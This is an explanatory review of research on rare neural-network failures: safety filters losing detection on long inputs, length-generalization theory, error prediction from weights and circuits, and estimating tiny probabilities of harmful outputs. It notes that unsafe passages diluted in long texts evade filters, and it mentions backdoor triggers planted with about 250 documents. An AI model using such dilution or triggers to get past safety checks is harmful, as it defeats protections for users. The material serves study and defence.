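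The researchers then intervened on texts of about 8,000 words or more. Hiding everything but the unsafe passage and the standard instructions raised detection from 48 to 70 percent. Keeping an equal amount of random filler instead lowered it to 24 percent, so shortening the input alone didn't help. In another test, they multiplied attention to the unsafe passage by eight in the 5 percent of attention heads that most consistently favoured such passages. This raised detection by 6 percentage points, while the same change in random heads had almost no effect. These heads contribute to detection, but weak attention in them accounts for only part of the failure.

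Chen and colleagues also compared each of the six filters with the general model its developers had fine-tuned to make it. On the longest texts, heads ranked similarly in both by attention to the unsafe passage, with correlations of at least 0.74. But the top 5 percent of heads accounted for 8 to 20 percentage points more of that attention in the filters than in the original models. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened heads that already retrieved such passages.

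This looks like a misapplied mechanism. The filters use the same heads on short and long texts, but in long texts the signal from the passage becomes too weak to determine the answer. The strengthening persists in texts far longer than typical safety examples, so some of what the filters learned carries over to long texts.

### Repairing the filters

If dilution causes most of the errors, giving a filter less text at a time should help. *Chunked detection* splits a text into segments of 64 to 512 words, runs the filter on each, and labels the whole text unsafe if the filter flags any segment. Chen and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, which sharpens attention in selected heads. For both methods, they used a table to choose the settings for each filter, text length and type of text.

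They scored most results with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $R$ is the share of unsafe texts that the filter detects and $P$ is the share of its alarms that are correct. On the main benchmark, the average $F_1$ of six filters fell from 83 percent at 256 words to 40 percent at 32,768. With chunked detection it was 79 percent at the longer length, so the method recovered nearly all of the loss. Across five benchmarks, chunked detection raised the average score by 22 points and attention sharpening raised it by 13. The filters that were already robust gained little.

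These results may understate the number of false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of harmless segments, independently of each other, it wrongly flags a text of $N$ segments with probability

$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

A text of 32,768 words contains 128 segments of 256 words. If the false-alarm rate per segment, $f$, is 0.1 percent, the filter would flag 12 percent of harmless texts of that length. If $f$ is 1 percent, it would flag 72 percent. The researchers removed all Wikipedia text that any of several filters flagged as unsafe, which makes false alarms less likely in the test than in ordinary use. But chunked detection still raised $F_1$ by 12 to 24 points with filler from conversations, code and Chinese articles.

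Splitting a text also removes context. OpenAI points out in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that an ordinary request can mean something different after earlier signs of distress. A filter that checks each part separately can't take those earlier signs into account.

### Training on long safety examples

The other *LongSafety* project, by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), tests the effect of scarce safety data most directly. They built a training set of 17,000 safety examples averaging 40,900 tokens, and a short version with the same questions and answers but without the long texts. They mixed each version with general long-text examples and fine-tuned two models on the mixtures. The table shows the percentage of safe choices on a multiple-choice test with long inputs.

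| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| Short safety examples and general long examples | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Long safety examples and general long examples | 54.5 | 63.7 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety examples and long general examples can't replace long safety examples. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because short safety examples produced more than 60 percent of the improvement that long ones did in both models. The remaining gap of 4 to 5 points is about two standard errors on a test of 1,000 questions, if the results are independent.

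The short version also removed the documents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Lu and colleagues found that a few hundred relevant words can make answers less safe. Training on shortened documents would show whether the extra benefit came from length or from practice with documents.

Training on long safety examples helped even at lengths beyond those used in training. Huang and colleagues used training examples of at most 32,000 tokens. In a run without the general long examples, Qwen2.5-7B's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 49.6 to 64.6 percent. Without any safety training, its scores at 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens were within 2 points of each other. On this test, then, the model needed better safety behaviour on long inputs in general rather than separate training for each length.

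OpenAI reported in May 2026 that changes to its policies and training had improved safe responses in long, high-risk conversations by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. The announcement gives no starting rates, so it's unclear how many failures remain. OpenAI had earlier reported that an update to GPT-5 was more than 95 percent reliable in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Studies of deliberate attacks also find that safety declines with length. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports fewer safe answers as hostile conversations continue, but it doesn't attribute the decline to accumulated text alone.

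Refusal rates by input length are hard to find for the leading models of 2026. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports separate results for single requests and multi-turn conversations. But the number of turns is a poor measure of length, because a single request that includes a book can be much longer than a ten-turn conversation. To separate the three explanations in such a model, its developer could vary the amount of safety training data that consists of long inputs. The developer could then test harmful and harmless requests at each length, while independently varying how much of the text is harmful.

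## Can these failures be predicted in advance?

Researchers found most of the failures described so far by testing trained networks until they failed. In a few cases, earlier evidence pointed to particular inputs. This evidence came from counts of how often training covers each distance, embedding rows that training had barely changed, and an analysis of how sorting networks find the next number. A good prediction would identify which inputs a network will get wrong, or at least estimate how many. Researchers have tried to make such predictions from the task, the network's weights, its circuits and samples of its output.

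### Tasks that a short program can solve

RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what the layers of a transformer can compute. RASP-L is a version that restricts how programs can use positions. The *RASP-L conjecture* holds that transformers are likely to handle inputs longer than those in training exactly when a simple RASP-L program solves the task. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that the conjecture had experimental support but no proof. RASP-L had also not been fully defined, which made it hard to show that no RASP-L program solves a given task.

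Huang and colleagues proved a related theorem about an idealized learner. For each length $n$, this learner picks a transformer with a context window of $n$ that is correct on every input up to length $n/2$ and has nearly the lowest possible complexity. The complexity measure penalizes large weights and attention between far-apart positions, among other things. For a certain class of tasks, the theorem guarantees that the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length $n$ once $n$ is large enough. Real training doesn't choose networks this way, and the theorem doesn't specify how large $n$ has to be.

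One way to show that the guarantee covers a task is to write a program for it in C-RASP, a fully defined relative of RASP-L. In its basic form, C-RASP can combine information from different positions only by counting:

$$C(i) = \#\{\,j \le i : B(j)\,\}$$

A C-RASP program can count the positions up to $i$ where some condition $B$ holds. It can decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s, a task called *majority*, by counting both and comparing the counts. It can't decide parity, because that requires testing whether a count is odd. The theory therefore predicts that networks will succeed on longer strings for majority and fail for parity.

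In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on inputs of 8 to 32 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 256. Both predictions held. Some networks solved majority at every length, but none solved parity, even at the training lengths.

But the parity prediction may have been right for the wrong reason. In another experiment, with 8-bit strings, the networks got only 50 to 59 percent of their own training examples right. Only 256 such strings exist, so a network could in principle have memorized the answers. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has trouble finding a solution because changing any single bit reverses the answer. Liu and colleagues' earlier transformers did learn parity at a fixed length, which also suggests that the difficulty depends on the training set-up.

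### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories on 19 tasks, which included finding a symbol by its position, checking nested brackets, adding binary numbers and tracing paths through graphs. They worked out what each theory predicted for each task and tested the predictions in three ways. First, they trained small transformers on one length at a time. Second, they tested networks on inputs up to eight times as long as those in training. Third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

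The table shows how many of the predictions from three of the theories were correct. C-RASP did best in all three tests. The star-free theory assumes that each attention head attends to exactly one token. TC⁰ predicts success on any task that a shallow circuit with counting gates could solve. The last row, calculated from the published results, shows the number of correct predictions for a rule that always predicts failure.

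| Source of the prediction | Trained lengths (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Language models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| TC⁰ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| "Fails on every task" | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP is therefore somewhat useful for predicting how small transformers behave, but for the language models its predictions were less accurate than always predicting failure. Across all the theories, predictions of failure were right much more often than predictions of success. This makes sense because many predictions of success are based only on the existence of suitable weights, which training may not find.

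C-RASP wrongly predicted failure on longer inputs for a lookup task in which the network finds an earlier copy of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. Counting is a poor way to do this, but attention does it easily, and 5 of the 27 network designs succeeded at every length. C-RASP also wrongly predicted success on two bracket tasks with limited nesting, where every design failed. No single positional encoding worked for all the tasks.

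These theories make predictions about whole tasks, so they are too coarse to predict many of the failures in this reference. The sorting networks that failed on consecutive numbers had the same architecture and task as those that succeeded, and differed only in their random seed. A theory based on what an architecture can compute, or on how hard a task is to learn, would make the same prediction for both groups.

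### How long the training examples must be

Another recent result, from Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn's *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), concerns the training data for transformers that have no positional encoding and round every internal number to a fixed set of values. They proved that for any two such transformers there is a length $C$ such that if the two agree on every string up to length $C$, they agree on all strings.

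A transformer of this kind passes through a series of stages as it reads a string, and it can't return to an earlier one because whatever enters its memory stays there. There are at most $C$ stages, so if two of these transformers disagree on any string, they also disagree on some string of at most $C$ symbols.

If the training strings are shorter than $C$, the theorem guarantees nothing about longer ones. If they are only just long enough, few of them pass through all the stages, so learning requires an enormous number of strings. With an alphabet of $s$ symbols and $N$ random training strings of up to $K$ symbols, the error rate on longer strings is at most proportional to

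$$\frac{1}{N \cdot a_C(K)},$$

where $a_C(K)$ is the chance of getting at least $C$ successes in $K$ tries that each succeed with probability $1/s$.

Suppose $s = 2$ and $C = 10$. With $K = 10$, $a_C(K)$ is 1 in 1,024. With $K = 20$, it is 0.59, so doubling the length reduces the required number of strings about 600-fold. Doubling the length again to 40 raises $a_C(K)$ to almost 1, which cuts the number by less than half. The sorting networks showed a similar effect, because longer training lists contained many more small gaps.

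The two formulas for $C$ grow exponentially, one with attention head width and the other with alphabet size. They are worst-case limits and would be far too large to use for a language model. Still, Henry and colleagues give a reason to expect that a few long examples can teach a model more than many short ones with the same total number of tokens.

### Deriving an error rate from ten parameters

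A prediction about a particular network has to use its weights. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, published *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks for this purpose. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and were trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

One of these networks has ten parameters and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one. The network has two neurons, whose values $h$ start at zero and change after each number:

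$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_t + w\,x_t)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network then computes a score for each position and picks the higher one.

ARC also built a version by hand that is always right. Given 3 and then 5, it works like this:

1. After the 3, the neurons would be 3 and −3, which ReLU turns into 3 and 0.
2. After the 5, the first neuron is 5 − 3 = 2. The second would be 3 − 5 = −2, which becomes 0.
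3. Position 0 gets a score of 2 and position 1 gets −2, so the network picks position 0, where the 3 is.

The trained network does nearly the same thing with slightly imprecise weights. The difference between its two scores is

$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1,$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive. Plotted on a plane with axes $x_0$ and $x_1$, the possible inputs fall into six wedges that meet at the origin, and each wedge has its own values of $a_0$ and $a_1$. The sign of $\Delta$ determines the answer. In four of the wedges, it is always right. In the other two, $a_0$ and $a_1$ should be equal but differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048.

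In these two wedges, the network switches its answer along the line $a_0x_0 = a_1x_1$ instead of along $x_0 = x_1$. The angle between the two lines is about half of 1/2,048 of a radian. The test inputs come from a bell curve that is equally dense in all directions, so the error rate is the share of the full circle that lies between the lines. Adding the two wedges together gives

$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^{-11}}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

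This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The calculation also shows that the errors occur on pairs of numbers that differ by less than about 0.05 percent. Random testing would need tens of thousands of inputs to estimate the rate, and more to reveal the pattern.

The method quickly becomes impractical for larger networks. A 32-parameter network that reads three numbers is 98.5 percent accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in its weights to estimate that accuracy about as efficiently as random sampling would.

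ARC could not fully analyze a 432-parameter network that reads ten numbers. It identified the roles of five of the network's 16 neurons, which track quantities such as the largest number so far with one number left out. Using this idea, ARC built a larger network by hand that was right 99 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent for the trained one. But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the errors from approximating them add up. Checking every linear piece of the network isn't feasible either, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps.

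This network is wrong on about one input in 21, so its errors aren't rare. ARC would still consider it a major breakthrough to estimate its accuracy from the weights as efficiently as random sampling does. Deriving the rate of a one-in-a-billion failure in a language model from its weights is much further away.

### Circuits that leave out the errors

Interpretability researchers usually study only part of a network, such as the circuit behind one behaviour. The GPT-2 circuits described in the first section were tested on sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, where the correct completion is the other name. The circuits reproduced nearly all of the model's correct answers but fewer than half of its errors.

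Zhang and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the gap, including that the search for a circuit includes few errors. In one test with Google's Gemma-2 model on science questions, 38 percent of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, but the resulting circuit still reproduced 80.3 percent of the correct answers and only 54.4 percent of the errors. For the GPT-2 task, giving errors half the weight in the search raised agreement on them from 9.3 to 37.0 percent but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7 to 91.0 percent.

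Some of the gap arises because a model's errors often come when two answers have nearly equal scores, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice. When the researchers compared errors with correct answers where the scores were equally close, the gap shrank or disappeared on some of the science questions but remained on the GPT-2 task.

In the most useful experiment, researchers put attention heads back into a GPT-2 circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. On 26,000 new prompts, the full model made 225 errors, and the original circuit reproduced 14.2 percent of them. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence raised this to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding random heads helped less. In some cases, the restored heads changed which name the later heads retrieved.

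The extended circuit can therefore predict many specific errors on prompts that weren't used to build it. But the researchers chose the additions by looking at errors the model had already made. This method can predict errors similar to known ones, but it offers little help with kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet.

### Errors that follow simple rules

In an arithmetic task, nearly all of a network's errors turned out to follow simple rules. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers on a calculation from the Collatz sequence, a well-known puzzle about whole numbers. Starting from an odd number $n$, the calculation has two loops:

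1. Replace $n$ with $(3n+1)/2$ until the result is even. This takes $k$ steps.
2. Halve the result until it is odd. This takes $k'$ steps.

For example, 13 becomes 20, then 10, then 5, so $k = 1$ and $k' = 2$. In general, the answer is

$$\frac{(3/2)^k\,(n+1) - 1}{2^{k'}}.$$

The researchers trained 56 models on numbers up to a trillion, using a different base to write the numbers for each model. The best models were right 99.7 percent of the time, and the worst only 25 percent. All 56 learned the task one pair of loop lengths at a time and in the same order, beginning with $k = k' = 1$.

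When a loop was too long, the model usually did the right arithmetic with the wrong number of steps. If it had learned the value of $k$ but not such a large $k'$, it used the largest $k'$ it had learned for that $k$. For example, a model that had learned only $k' = 1$ would turn 13 into 10 instead of 5. If $k$ was too large, the model mostly used the largest $k$ it had learned, with $k' = 1$. Rules like these explained about 90 percent of the errors.

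These are clear examples of a misapplied mechanism. Anyone who knows which loop lengths a model has learned can predict where it will fail and what it will answer. Charton and Narayanan found the rules without looking inside the models. They could use the known mathematics of Collatz sequences to sort the inputs into the right classes, whereas the circuit researchers had no such description of their task.

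Long loops are also rare. A pair of loop lengths occurs with probability $2^{-(k+k')}$, so each extra step halves the probability. Rarity could therefore explain the failures, and the researchers tested this by training new models on data with many more long first loops. The new models that used odd bases failed almost completely. Among those with even bases, accuracy rose from 99.7 to 100 percent in base 24 but fell from 89.5 to 49.3 percent in base 50, and most did no better than before.

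Longer loops are rarer, and they are also harder because a model needs the last $k + k' + 1$ binary digits of the number to work out their lengths. The common short loops may also help a model learn the longer ones, so making short loops scarcer could do harm. Class frequency correctly predicts the order in which models learn the classes, but adding rare examples isn't a reliable way to fix the errors.

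### Estimating probabilities too small to measure

It may be possible to estimate how likely a failure is without knowing which inputs will cause it. Random testing works only for fairly common failures. If a failure occurs once in a billion inputs, a test with 65,000 inputs will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be zero.

Wu and Hilton (2024) call this problem *low-probability estimation* in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as Python code or Spanish words. For each combination of model and text type, they chose 256 tokens that the model ranked first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random inputs. They measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs per combination. Each method then had to estimate them with only 65,536 runs.

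The first type of method, *importance sampling*, deliberately picks inputs that are likely to cause the output and then corrects for having picked them. If $p$ is the original distribution of inputs and $q$ the new one, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{output}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{output}]\right].$$

Suppose that a model produces the output when, and only when, a text ends with a certain word, and that one text in a million does. If the new distribution puts that word at the end of half of the texts, half of the runs will produce the output. Each of those runs counts for $0.000001/0.5$, or 2 in a million, so the average over all runs is the correct one in a million. The difficult part is finding which inputs to favour, and the researchers used gradients to do this.

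The second type, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need to find such an input. The best version runs the model on $n$ random texts and splits each internal state just before the output into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make $n^2$ artificial states, and counts how many would produce the output. With 65,536 runs, that is about 4 billion states. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

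Both types did better than random testing, and importance sampling did best. However, many of the estimates were zero, so the researchers adjusted them using known probabilities before comparing the methods. In real use, those probabilities would be unknown.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without that adjustment, using a score that can handle estimates of zero. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced the output, so it estimated the probability as zero. Activation extrapolation avoided this but tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest outputs.

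Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be the last of nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. The method searches among internal states, moving closer to the unwanted output at each step, and multiplies the chances of the steps together. It usually had the lowest error when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older extrapolation method did better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on which mistake is worse.

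So far these experiments cover single tokens in very small models. Wu and Hilton point out that the failures people worry about usually involve long outputs or a series of actions.

### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wanted to predict from a small test how a model would behave once many more people used it. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that it nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*.

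The highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to grow as the set gets larger, and the researchers found that it often grows in a regular way. Let $Q(n)$ be the value that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-\beta},$$

where $c$ and $\beta$ depend on the model and the behaviour. They estimated both from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test.

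Suppose that $-\log Q$ is 20 for one prompt in 100 and 15 for one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\log Q$ by 0.75, so it should be about 11.3 for one prompt in 10,000 and 8.4 for one in 100,000. The corresponding probabilities rise from 2 in a billion to about 2 in 10,000, though nobody has tested a prompt that dangerous.

In the main experiments, the behaviour was a specific harmful answer about one of 19 dangerous substances. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent over all the settings they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Fitting a simple bell-shaped curve to all the prompts did worse and underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for their method.

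These forecasts assume that future prompts resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when people change their prompts to exploit a model, which is the case that matters most for exploitable failures. Someone forecasting from a sample of ordinary Go games would have predicted that KataGo almost never loses a large ring of stones, but an opponent who aimed for such positions beat it in nearly every game.

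### Why a rare error can be close to most inputs

A small change to an input can cause an error that almost never occurs on random inputs. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) shows this in a simple case where the inputs are random points on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere.

Take a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. Each coordinate of a random point follows approximately a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. Now suppose that a network is wrong only where the first coordinate is unusually large, in a cap that covers one millionth of the surface. On a bell curve, one value in a million is more than 4.75 standard deviations above the average, so the cap begins at

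$$\frac{4.75}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.21.$$

A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it is only about 0.21 from the nearest error, while two random points are typically about 1.41 apart. A million random tests would find about one error on average, even though a small change could move most points to an error.

Errors scattered over the sphere would be even closer to most inputs, because a cap leaves more points far away than any other region of the same area. Making the errors rarer increases this distance only slightly. If they covered a billionth of the surface instead of a millionth, the distance would grow from 0.21 to 0.27. In 10,000 dimensions, errors covering a millionth of the surface would be only about 0.05 away.

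Real inputs aren't spread evenly over a sphere, and a text can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. The result also doesn't establish how hard it is to find the nearest error. But it shows that a low error rate on random inputs can't by itself prove that errors are hard to reach.

*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for long sequences without relying on geometry. If a learned function is noticeably wrong on even one sequence, it fails on some possible distribution of longer sequences, namely one in which the bad sequence always occurs. Any guarantee for longer inputs must therefore assume something about which inputs will occur, unless the network has learned the task perfectly.

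One theoretical guarantee covers a simplified attention model, which handles longer inputs well if each prediction depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens, the other tokens are random background, and some further conditions hold. In the same work's experiments on artificial tasks, networks also did better on longer inputs when each prediction depended on fewer tokens. The guarantee does not apply when someone deliberately chooses the background tokens, because they are then no longer random.

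### How many examples are enough

Many rare inputs cause no trouble. Altabaa and colleagues' majority networks worked on inputs eight times the training length, and the LSTMs in the flip-flop experiments remembered a single bit across gaps that almost never occurred in training. In both cases, the unusual input required only steps that the network had already learned from common inputs.

There is no fixed number of examples below which networks fail. About 250 planted documents were enough to teach language models of every tested size to respond to a trigger phrase. But the best base-24 Collatz model never got an input right when the first loop had 11 or more steps, even though such inputs make up about one in 1,000 and the model had trained on roughly 290,000 of them. Working out a loop length from a number written in base 24 is much harder than memorizing a response to a phrase. Frequency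 therefore doesn't help much in predicting failures without some idea of how difficult the inputs are and what the network can learn about them from other examples.

### What changes with scale

Larger models may have fewer rare failures, or they may have different ones. In the test of seven theories, language models and small transformers failed on different tasks. Small transformers learned the majority task and learned to find a symbol by its position in lists of up to 256 symbols, while the language models managed both only on short inputs. But the language models could check whether a graph contains a given connection, which the small transformers couldn't learn when trained only on final answers.

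This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the small networks trained on each task while the language models saw only a description and three solved examples. Step-by-step reasoning also made a large difference. With it on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at the longest length tested, though the exceptions included binary addition and the bracket tasks.

Comparisons within one family of models are more informative, but their results are mixed. The larger of two Llama-3.1 models had trouble with fewer tokens than the smaller one. However, larger OPT models were more sensitive to unusual positions, and larger flip-flop networks weren't consistently better on rare strings.

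More computation during use can reduce failures, but it can also change when they occur. When KataGo searched further ahead, it avoided many of its old mistakes, but after more training, the program trained to beat it set its traps earlier in the game.

Wider use also gives rare failures more chances to occur. A failure with a probability of one in 100 million per request would happen about ten times in a billion requests. If the failure is ten times rarer in a new model but people use that model ten times as much, it will happen about as often as before.
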